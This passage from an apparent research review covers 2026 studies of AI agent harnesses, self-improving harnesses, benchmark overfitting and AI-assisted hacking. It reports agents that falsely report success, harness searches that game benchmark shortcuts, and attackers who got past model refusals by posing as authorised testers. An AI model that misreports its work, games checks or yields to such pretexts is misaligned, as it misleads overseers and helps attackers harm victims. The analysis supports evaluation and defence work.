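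Much of that last gap may have come from faults in the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex, but Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, with 100% against 92% in Claude Code. The three-task difference for Opus 4.6 could be chance, but the difference for GPT-5.4 is far too large to be. CORE-Agent worked well with Opus 4.6 and badly with GPT-5.4, while all three models scored at least 90% in their developers' own coding agents.

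*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised and general agents on 108 tasks in scientific visualisation, such as drawing the flow of a fluid or the structure of a molecule. The specialised agents ran on the same two models as the general ones. The scores below are out of 100, and a language model assigned most of them using criteria written by experts. Where there were two specialised agents, the specialised column gives the better one's score.

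| Kind of task | Specialised, Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Specialised, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 3D data | 37.4 | 62.6 | 30.8 | 60.2 |
| Molecules | 60.2 | 61.5 | 45.7 | 62.3 |
| Biological images | 57.7 | 52.8 | 66.7 | 41.9 |
| Shape analysis (topology) | 32.1 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 76.4 |
| Identifying unknown objects | 42.2 | 41.5 | 26.7 | 43.3 |

The general agents won seven of the ten comparisons, several by a wide margin. They generally used more tokens because they had to explore the software and correct their own scripts. The specialised agent for biological images won with both models, although its lead with Sonnet 4.5 was small compared with the variation between runs.

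A specialised harness can make a cheap model competitive in data analysis, as it did in security. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, which uses a language model to learn readable rules for making predictions from tables. With the small model Flash-Lite, CLIPPER made about as many errors as Codex and Claude Code did with frontier models, and it cost about four cents per run.

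### Business workflows

The main contrary evidence comes from Ivanov and colleagues, who set up a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shell, access to the company's database and 20 scenarios. In one scenario, one customer wanted 40 office chairs and another wanted 30, with different deadlines and budgets. The agent had to allocate stock, schedule production and buy parts while keeping a profit margin of at least 25% and minimising costs.

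On the ten easiest scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% with no tools made for Odoo. As the number of decisions and constraints grew, the agents first produced plans that worked but cost too much, and then began to break the constraints. Ivanov and colleagues identify four kinds of failure:

- **Careless shortcuts.** The agent understood a rule but wrote code that didn't implement it, as when it picked out American vendors by their names.
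- **Invented facts.** An agent looking for water-damaged circuit boards assumed that the company kept them in a fridge. It searched for a fridge in the database, found none, and concluded that someone had thrown the boards away.
- **Ignored rules.** An agent split an employee's holiday into separate days, although the policy required consecutive ones.
- **Overconfidence.** The agents almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

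Ivanov and colleagues expect tools and safeguards made for a particular business to remain important for now, though they didn't test any. Such tools could plausibly prevent some of these failures. For example, a purchasing tool could reject any vendor whose recorded country is not the United States, and a leave-booking tool could refuse to split a holiday. But someone has to foresee each mistake, and a check on leave bookings won't catch mistakes with circuit boards. The evidence is also limited because both models date from 2025 and people found many of the harder scenarios difficult without a computer's help.

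Tools made for a business can also limit what an agent can do. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used the same models with a terminal, a web browser or a set of ready-made tools on 729 tasks in three business platforms. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 78.7% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.22, and the browser agent completed 79.9% at $3.97. The agent with ready-made tools completed only 39.2%. On one platform it had 83 tools, but many tasks needed an action that none of them offered. Replacing the narrow tools with one that could send any request to the platform closed nearly all of the gap.

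The two studies are compatible. Bechard and colleagues tested tools that limited what the agent could do, whereas Ivanov and colleagues had in mind tools that would catch its mistakes. The tasks in the larger study were also simple, most needing only a few requests to one platform, so its results agree with the high scores on the ten easy Odoo scenarios but don't show how a terminal agent would handle the hard ones.

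### Conditions for success

The studies suggest three conditions under which a general agent is likely to do well. Only the second has direct experimental support, because the evidence for the others comes from comparisons between different tasks and software.

Even business software has features that are hard for an agent to reach through code. One of the platforms in Bechard and colleagues' study lets an administrator act as another user. The browser agent did this in two clicks, while the terminal agent failed every time because the action depended on information stored in the browser. Another feature, a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows, had no public programming interface.

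**The agent can check its results.** Arnal and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing tools from their simple loop on a sample of 72 theorems. With all its tools, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 43 or 44. It proved 44 without the tool for searching Lean's library, but four without the two tools that ran Lean and returned its error messages. Losing those two tools took Gemini 3.7 Flash from 36–38 proofs to one. The models could still read and edit files and had the same budget, so they evidently depended on the checker to find and repair their mistakes.

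A check helps only if it measures the right thing. In Merler and colleagues' study, the agents had to infer some goals from the simulator's rewards and images. In a cube-sorting task, Astra's programs chose each cube's bin by the cube's position in a list. The rule worked with four cubes but failed every time with 20. When the agent could read the simulator's source code, which stated the correct bin for each cube, its success rate rose from 43% to 95%. The business agents got even less help from Odoo, which rejected badly formed requests but accepted a purchase that broke company policy.

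**The necessary knowledge is written down where the agent can find it.** The model may already have it from training. Arnal and colleagues gave Opus 5 the textbook's proof of each theorem, but it made almost no difference (204 theorems with it, 200 without). Codex did badly on biological images partly because it didn't know the version of the imaging program it was using, and Ai and colleagues had given it no documentation or internet access. It sometimes saved a picture of the program's whole window instead of the image.

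An agent can sometimes write down the missing knowledge itself. Bechard and colleagues let agents keep notes from one task to the next. On ERPNext, a lesser-known business platform, the agent wrote 25 files of advice, including a warning that one setting did the opposite of what its name suggested. Its success rate rose by 5.3 points. On GitLab, which has thorough public documentation, it wrote only two files and gained 1.6 points.

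Knowledge of an industry is harder to acquire this way. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) built 17 prediction problems from fields such as insurance and healthcare, and designed them so that standard methods would do poorly without knowledge of the field. They ranked the AI systems against 29 teams of people who were free to use AI. With Claude Opus 4.7 and ten minutes per problem, Claude Code would have come tenth. MorphMind, a data-analysis tool, would have come ninth with the same model, and Julius AI, another such tool, eleventh. These ranks overstate how well the AI systems did, because a team scored zero on every problem it skipped. The specialised tools made little difference, and the best teams, which combined AI with their own knowledge of the field, did much better than all three AI systems.

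Written knowledge is also of little use if the agent can't pick it out from similar material. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) tested coding agents on questions that required them to find the right files in large collections of data. Even the best agents chose the wrong data in nearly 20% of the tasks.

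## Who writes the harness now?

In the robot-planning tests, Claude Code and Codex wrote the specialised programs themselves. A user can also get a specialised harness without knowing how to build one, because models can write and improve harnesses and experts have published some of theirs. But automatic improvement usually needs a set of tasks with a reliable score, and much of the reported gain in studies comes from quirks of the test tasks or from extra computation.

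### Three ways for the expertise to spread

Engineering knowledge can leave an expert team in three ways:

- **Training.** The model learns the skill, as Cursor's model learned to summarise its own context.
- **Writing on request.** The model writes or improves a harness when a user asks for one.
- **Publication.** The experts release their harness, and other people download it.

The owners of a harness can prevent its publication by keeping the file private. But when the expertise is trained into a model, or the model can write a harness on request, a developer can withhold that expertise only by restricting the model. Keeping a model-written harness private achieves little if someone else can ask the same model for another.

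Cloudflare's staff asked a model to help write their harnesses for finding security flaws. They used Mythos Preview to "build on, tailor, and improve" their existing harnesses to suit the model's strengths, so the model started from designs by people who had already seen a plain coding agent fail at the job. Cloudflare says the first steps are simple because a team can ask the model for help, but it doesn't say which of the later ideas came from the model.

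The same caution applies to Fuzzing Brain, the AIxCC finalist that used AI to write over 90% of its code. According to Zhang and colleagues, its system ran 23 strategies, each in its own short program. This design kept the engineering simple, but academic researchers chose it. The team's fourth place shows that a model can save experts most of the programming, but it doesn't show that a beginner could have entered the contest.

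### A harness that rewrites itself

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, automated the work of a harness builder, who watches an agent fail, changes the harness and tests it again. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The system begins with a basic coding agent and 60 programming tasks that have automatic tests. It keeps an archive of every version of the harness, including the source code and logs of the tasks that version attempted. It then repeats four steps:

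1. **Choose.** The system either tests an existing version on another task or picks a version to modify.
2. **Propose a change.** The agent receives its own source code and logs of earlier runs, and rewrites part of the code. The logs may show a single failure, one version's runs on two tasks, or two versions' runs on the same task. Two tasks can reveal a recurring weakness, and two versions can show what the more successful one did differently.
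3. **Test.** The system runs the new version on some of the tasks and records which ones it solves.
4. **Keep what helps.** Every version stays in the archive, but the system is more likely to build on those with good results.

To choose which version to test, the system makes a random guess at each version's success rate and picks the version with the highest guess. For a version with *s* successes and *f* failures, the guesses average (1 + *s*) ÷ (2 + *s* + *f*). Eight successes in ten tests give an average of 0.75. An untested version has an average of 0.5, but its guesses vary more widely, so it can still be chosen. To choose which version to modify, the system also counts the results of each version's descendants.

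Liu and colleagues ran the search with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with public weights. Each search produced 24 new versions of the harness and ran 200 tests, about eight per version. They then tried the best harness, without further changes, with other models and on other tasks. Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in several programming languages.

| Tasks used in the search | Tasks used in the final test | Model in the final test | Starting harness | Improved harness |
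|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The same 60 tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same 60 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | The same 60 tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot | The same tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot | Sample of SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot | Sample of SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7% | 55.0% |

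The harness clearly transferred to the two DeepSeek models, though only on tasks the search had already used. But the starting harness seems to have suited those models badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 45.0% of the tasks with it, while Qwen solved 68.3%, even though Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the stronger model. Much of the 30-point gain may therefore have come from fixing that poor fit.

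The last two rows are better evidence of a general improvement because the search never used those tasks. A large gain on the search tasks doesn't guarantee any gain elsewhere. An earlier method that learns only from single failures raised the Polyglot score to 77.9%, but its harness scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the original. The search also takes a lot of compute. The SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

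### Starting from a better harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to propose the changes and gave it a stronger starting point. The agent could search folders containing all earlier versions, scores and logs, just as it would search any code. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. In a text-classification test, access to the logs raised the median proposed harness's score to 50.0%, from 34.6% when the agent saw only the code and scores.

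The agent also learned to test changes separately, as Anthropic's engineer had from experience. Its early proposals combined structural fixes with prompt changes, and performance fell. It suspected the prompt changes, so it tested the structural fixes alone. It then tried a safer addition, which produced the best version of the run.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two public harnesses, including the hand-engineered Terminus-KIRA. The score rose from Terminus-KIRA's 74.7% to 76.4% with Opus 4.6, and from 33.7% to 37.6% with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The gain with Opus is between one and two of the 89 tasks, which chance could easily explain, and Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same tasks. Their text-classification result is more convincing. On nine datasets the search had not used, the new harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed one.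 Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

A model can also extend its harness during a task, without a scored set of tasks to practise on. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with mini-SWE-agent and adds a reminder after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. In one task, the model wrote a program to display library catalogue files, which were in an obscure format, in readable form. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 3.2 to 3.4 points with three other models. Each gain is within the range that repeat runs can produce, but all four models improved, and the cost per task hardly changed for most of them.

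### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

A revised harness can score higher because it is better designed, because it uses more computation, or because it exploits a quirk of the benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with two extra tests. In one, they gave the original harness as much computation as the revised one used. In the other, they disabled any shortcuts they could find in the revised harness.

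Suppose the original harness scores 40% and the revised one 60%. With equal computation, the original reaches 45%. Without its shortcuts, the revised harness falls to 50%. The 20-point gain then divides as follows:

- Extra computation: 45 − 40 = 5 points
- Overfitting, meaning shortcuts that work only on this benchmark: 60 − 50 = 10 points
- Possible real improvement: 50 − 45 = 5 points

Ding and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model, benchmark and improvement method, and 21 showed a gain too large to be noise. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper bound on real improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

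One of the benchmarks, LiveMath, consists of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, and all three improvement methods found the shortcut of picking it without doing the mathematics. Testing on new questions from the same benchmark didn't reveal the shortcut because many of them had the same flaw. With the smallest model, one revised harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

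In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Claude Opus 4.8 expanded a harness from 66 lines of code to 503. The harness was supposed to help a language model do the chores, but it completed every chore in the search set without calling the model. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the goal. Merler and colleagues wanted programs that could control a robot without a model, while Ding and colleagues wanted a harness that would help the model with unfamiliar tasks.

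The 54% average also depends heavily on these two benchmarks, which supplied 13 of the 21 gains. On SWE-bench, an average of about 90% of the gain across five combinations could be real improvement. Even there, two of the five revised harnesses did worse than the original on new tasks, and the search found no improvement for Opus 4.8, the strongest model.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that evolving the harness produced no average gain on new tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to select a harness and 34 for the final test. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. They suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most tasks that current models can solve. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a similar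 limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.8% of the same benchmark with the starting harness, and none of ten revised versions did better.

Other searches did produce gains that carried over. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed from a plain shell with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks kept out of the search. *MetaVul* (2026) applied the method to security, using pairs of functions, one flawed and the other its repaired version. The best improvement on new pairs was 25.8 points. This addresses the weakness of Fort's small models, which flagged repaired code as faulty. However, every pair exists because someone found a flaw and fixed it, so the method still relies on expert work.

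The largest gains came from unfamiliar games, where the model revised the harness as it played. On ARC-AGI-3, Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one that Opus 4.8 could change, allowing 2,000 actions in each case. The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one that showed what had changed between two screens. Wang and colleagues tuned each harness to a single game, so the result shows fast adaptation to a new problem, not a better harness for games in general.

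Most of these studies measure success in one attempt, so a higher score can mean that the model solves the same tasks more reliably. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this by running each task many times. On a legal classification test, a revised harness raised a small model's single-attempt score by 25 points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts with the original harness. Over 64 attempts, the small model solved only three more of the 100 tasks with the revised harness than with the original, and fewer than a larger model solved with the original harness.

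There were exceptions where the harness controlled access to information. In a question-answering test, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page it needed, about a film producer, in 128 attempts. The revised harness searched for the connecting subject it had just identified. It found the page in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

### Harnesses that anyone can download

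The organisers of AIxCC arranged for the release of all seven finalists' systems, along with the contest's challenges and infrastructure. The systems aren't easy to use. Zhang and colleagues explain that the teams designed them for clusters of cloud computers and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas a small software project may have one machine and very little money. A follow-up project called OSS-CRS is working on this problem. The challenges may prove as useful as the systems, because developers could use these ready-made, scored tasks to improve other harnesses.

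AI companies also publish harnesses for defenders. Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) includes instruction files for identifying likely threats, scanning code, sorting reports and fixing flaws, as well as an automatic scanner that users can adapt. Anthropic offers these reference tools to all security teams but restricts access to the Mythos Preview model because of its potential for misuse (*Defend at the pace threats now demand*).

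Users still have to choose among such downloads. The public security skills in the Linux kernel tests varied widely in accuracy, and a beginner would have had no obvious way to tell which were more accurate.

### What a person still has to supply

An automatic search can optimize a harness for a given goal, but someone has to choose the goal. Cloudflare, for example, sets its harnesses to report too much because it would rather examine false alarms than miss real flaws. A small company with one security engineer might prefer fewer false alarms, even if it missed some flaws.

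Someone also has to supply a way to check whether changes to the harness help. When Wang and colleagues tried improving harnesses without giving the agent any test results, the average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Running the original harness five times and letting the model pick the best answer scored higher, at 72.3%.

The set of scored tasks can be small. Liu and colleagues used 60 for each search, and Ding and colleagues used 35 for LiveMath. But a small set makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), one revised harness raised the average score on four tasks kept out of the search from 0.375 to 0.725. When the researchers reran both harnesses on all 12 tasks, each solved two.

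Finally, someone has to judge the result. Lee and colleagues note that shortcuts in a harness are at least visible in its code, and they inspected theirs for material copied from the test tasks. Ding and colleagues had an AI agent look for shortcuts, but a person reviewed what it chose to disable. *Bad Genius* (2026) automates more of the judging by having a second agent search for a fair change to the benchmark that makes the gain disappear.

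Cloudflare had to judge the harness's output as well as its design. When Cloudflare let the model write its own repairs, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on. Spotting such a mistake takes knowledge of the software, not skill in building harnesses. A security engineer who has never built an agent could therefore take over much of this work, while an AI engineer with no security background would need someone else to check the repairs.

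## Does this remove expertise as a barrier to dangerous systems?

General-purpose harnesses largely remove expertise as a barrier to attacks on poorly protected computers. In 2026, people with little apparent skill broke into hundreds of systems with general coding agents or with attack tools that anyone can download. Expertise still matters for attacking well-defended targets and for any task where a novice can't easily tell whether a result is right. In biology and chemistry, someone also has to do the laboratory work, which a coding agent can't do.

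### The case for expertise as a barrier

An AI system that could break into computers would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else. Sceptics have argued that such systems are hard to build. Someone has to design the harness, which takes knowledge of both language models and computer security, and then keep repairing it as models, tools and targets change. Few people can do this, most of them have well-paid lawful jobs, and a gang that tried to recruit several would need a lot of money and might attract attention. On this view, a criminal who rents a powerful model would still lack much of what made the best systems work.

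The best systems of 2025 fit this description. Atlantis, the AIxCC winner, took dozens of specialists and a large budget to build. Anthropic accepts the historical part of the argument, saying in its *Project Glasswing* announcement that many flaws survived for years because only a few skilled experts could find and exploit them.

A newer version of the argument concerns how attackers organise their agents. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The group behind a 2025 espionage campaign, probably Chinese state hackers, scored 100 even though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It had built a harness that connected Claude Code to open-source security tools and let the agent carry out several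 stages of an attack in a row. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code*, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made four to six key decisions per campaign.

Guru and colleagues expect such harnesses to separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. If they are right, the worst attacks could depend more on engineers, even as ordinary attacks need them less. But a harness stops being a barrier once attackers can easily obtain it.

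### What people without training have done

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an outsider run code on a machine. The next morning, they had a complete, working exploit. This supports step 3 of the argument, that users no longer need to supply the engineering themselves, but it is an anecdote. Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried this or how often the attempts failed, and professional programmers at an AI company are not typical novices.

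Anthropic also claims more generally that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws have all "dropped dramatically". ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* reports that the security company Forescout found a similar change when it repeated a test of AI models after a year. In the first test, 55% of the models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to exploit a flaw. In the second, every model found flaws and more than half could produce exploits by themselves.

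The best record of an unskilled attacker using AI agents is a set of more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, including everything he typed. He ran the agents on someone else's server, and the owner found the intrusion and gave the files to the research group OALABS. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* says that he often gave only vague instructions. The agents worked out what was exposed, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money, and BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that he tried and failed to steal $4 million of cryptocurrency.

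*AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes a larger campaign that autumn by a Chinese-speaking hacker. Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher, watched the hacker's agents at work. The hacker's instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, roughly a short paragraph in English, but they sketched preferred tactics, so the hacker may have known something about hacking already. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said of one attack, "It's not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond what amateurs usually manage.

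Attacks on South Korean banks in the same period seem to have been similar. CNA's *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* reports that the security company CrowdStrike attributes them to a 26-year-old in China who probably couldn't have carried them out without AI. The suspect used Claude Code and a Chinese-made agent. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes how a Russian-speaking criminal whom Amazon considered unsophisticated used several commercial AI services earlier in the year to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

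Such cases go back to at least 2025, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-written ransomware. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) reports that hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal the records of 195 million people from Mexican government agencies, but it is unclear how skilled those hackers were.

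In all these cases, people still did part of the work.

| Case | What people still did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Built the harness, set the strategy, made the key decisions and directed the final removal of data | Access to government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
| Mexican government | Sent over 1,000 prompts to get past refusals, and turned to a second model when the first ran into problems | 150 gigabytes of stolen data |
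| 14 companies | Gave short instructions, reworded refused requests and tried to turn the data into money | At least 14 breaches, with no confirmed profit |
| Websites, autumn 2026 | Chose the kind of target, sketched tactics and set up a downloaded platform | More than 100 breaches in about 1,200 attempts |

The security company Rapid7 found the same division of labour in the cases it tracked. People chose the targets and objectives, while AI helped with tactics and carried out the steps, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

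These cases show what unskilled attackers can do, but not how common they are. Careless people are easier to catch, so they may be overrepresented. Many of the sources also sell security products or AI models. Guru and colleagues, whose data cover more attackers, found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. Skill would then account for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). But Claude judged the attackers' skill from their prompts, and the score partly measures how much the model could help, so it doesn't measure the damage done.

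The attacker who breached 14 companies relied on general coding agents. In the website campaign, the agents ran on Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating several agents, whose author says it wasn't designed for hacking. Investigators of the bank attacks found traces of Artex AI, a security-testing tool that most experts describe as open source, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police open formal AI bank hack probe*. So an attacker who needs a better harness than a plain agent can often download one, just as a defender can. For this kind of attack, step 3 holds whether the attacker uses a plain agent or downloads a harness.

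This also weakens the idea that only skilled groups will have the most dangerous harnesses. In September 2026, three months after Guru and colleagues' analysis, Anthropic reported that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. One operation in the report was an exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates.

### Access to models

Step 4 is the claim that lack of expertise no longer limits who can build a dangerous system. Access to models may still limit them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work than other users face.

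The man who breached 14 companies didn't need any of this, because he used Claude Opus, which was available to everyone. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude blocked him only nine times and Codex once, and he got past most of the blocks by presenting his work as authorised security testing. Thousands of professionals truthfully describe their work that way every day, and the OALABS researchers doubt that a model can reliably tell true claims from false ones. They also think that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who could switch to a less restricted model.

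Many of those less restricted models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Their developers can't monitor them or take them back, and users can often remove their training to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far they trail the best closed models. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the leading closed models from February. In AISI's simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

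Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so the same lag would put an open model of similar ability between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict this, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Those jumps matter for exploits because GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, and Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test. The lag may already be smaller for finding flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's October test on a real web service, GLM-5.3 found more flaws than any of the closed models.

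Restrictions on the strongest models therefore delay mainly the attacks that require those models. They do little to stop attackers who can succeed with the abilities models had last year.

### The price of an attack

Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Anyone looking for a new flaw in carefully written software therefore has to budget for the whole search. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

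Flaws that a developer has already announced are cheaper to exploit because the published fix shows where to look. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Anthropic said an exploit cost under $2,000 and took hours with Mythos Preview, compared with weeks for an expert. The model produced exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws.

The website campaign was even cheaper. Fagerland estimated that it used about $5,000 of tokens, or around $50 per successful break-in and $4 per website attempted. Costs also vary widely between models. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

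A cost of $20,000 would deter a curious teenager, but not a criminal group that expects to earn much more. It is less than a tenth of the credits Atlantis's developers had to build their system. Money still limits how many difficult targets an attacker can search, but it no longer restricts such searches to well-funded teams.

### Telling success from failure

Hacking suits novices because success is often obvious. The program crashes, or the attacker gains access and can see the files. With a crash detector, Carlini and colleagues had no false reports of memory errors in FFmpeg. An unskilled user can therefore start many attempts and keep the ones that work without understanding any of them.

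Where there is no such check, or where people don't use it, the results are much worse. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes the public exploit code that the security company VulnCheck reviews. Fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent flaw is announced. The most common reason VulnCheck rejects a submission is that it contains no exploit. Developers have the same problem with reports of flaws. The curl project closed its bug bounty in January 2026 because AI-written reports were overwhelming its staff.

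Even attackers with a real exploit can fail to use it properly. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's developer. They planned to use it on a large scale, but their implementation errors probably interfered with the plan.

### Defended targets

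The Russian-speaking attacker Amazon described got into firewalls that their owners had left exposed to the internet with weak passwords, without exploiting any flaws in the firewalls. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attacker moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences. Amazon concluded that AI had let the attacker work faster and at a larger scale, but hadn't made them more skilled.

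Other evidence suggests that defences make a difference. Only 54 of the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' data (6.5%) used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so a model's progress there overstates what it could do against an alert company. In the website campaign, fewer than one in ten attempts had succeeded by the time of Reuters' report. One of the successes, at the appliance company SharkNinja, affected a separate site that held only product support information.

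But large organisations have many systems, and some are weaker than others. In another of Fagerland's cases, the agents found nothing wrong with a big company's main application, kept searching, and eventually got in through a less protected system connected to it. A human attacker might have given up before then. South Korean banks were also breached, even though banks spend heavily on security. The authorities are still investigating how much of the hacking AI did.

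### Laboratory work

Biology and chemistry lack most of what makes hacking easy for a novice. An experiment can take days or weeks, and a failed one may reveal little about what went wrong. Nobody can run a thousand experiments overnight for $20 each. A novice also needs equipment, materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

The research group Active Site tested part of this in mid-2025 with a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The language-model group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the models tested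 are now well over a year old. The result is still good evidence that a lack of information was not the novices' main difficulty.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of operation that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some people are evidently seeking this kind of help, but a blocked request doesn't show that they could have used the answer. The success of hacking agents is also little evidence either way.

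### How much harm has followed?

By November 2026, more than 100,000 new software flaws had entered the public record that year, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed fairly steady, according to VulnCheck's figures in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). If the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000.

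By November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) reports for all of 2025. Other counts use different definitions but also show exploitation rising more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) covers figures from Cisco's security researchers, and *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers Google's.

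| Count | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: first half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco: one year to October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google: January to August 2026 | Doubled between January and August | Up about 67% on the 2025 monthly average |

The last figure comes from comparing 141 exploited flaws in eight months of 2026 (17.6 a month) with 127 in all of 2025 (10.6 a month).

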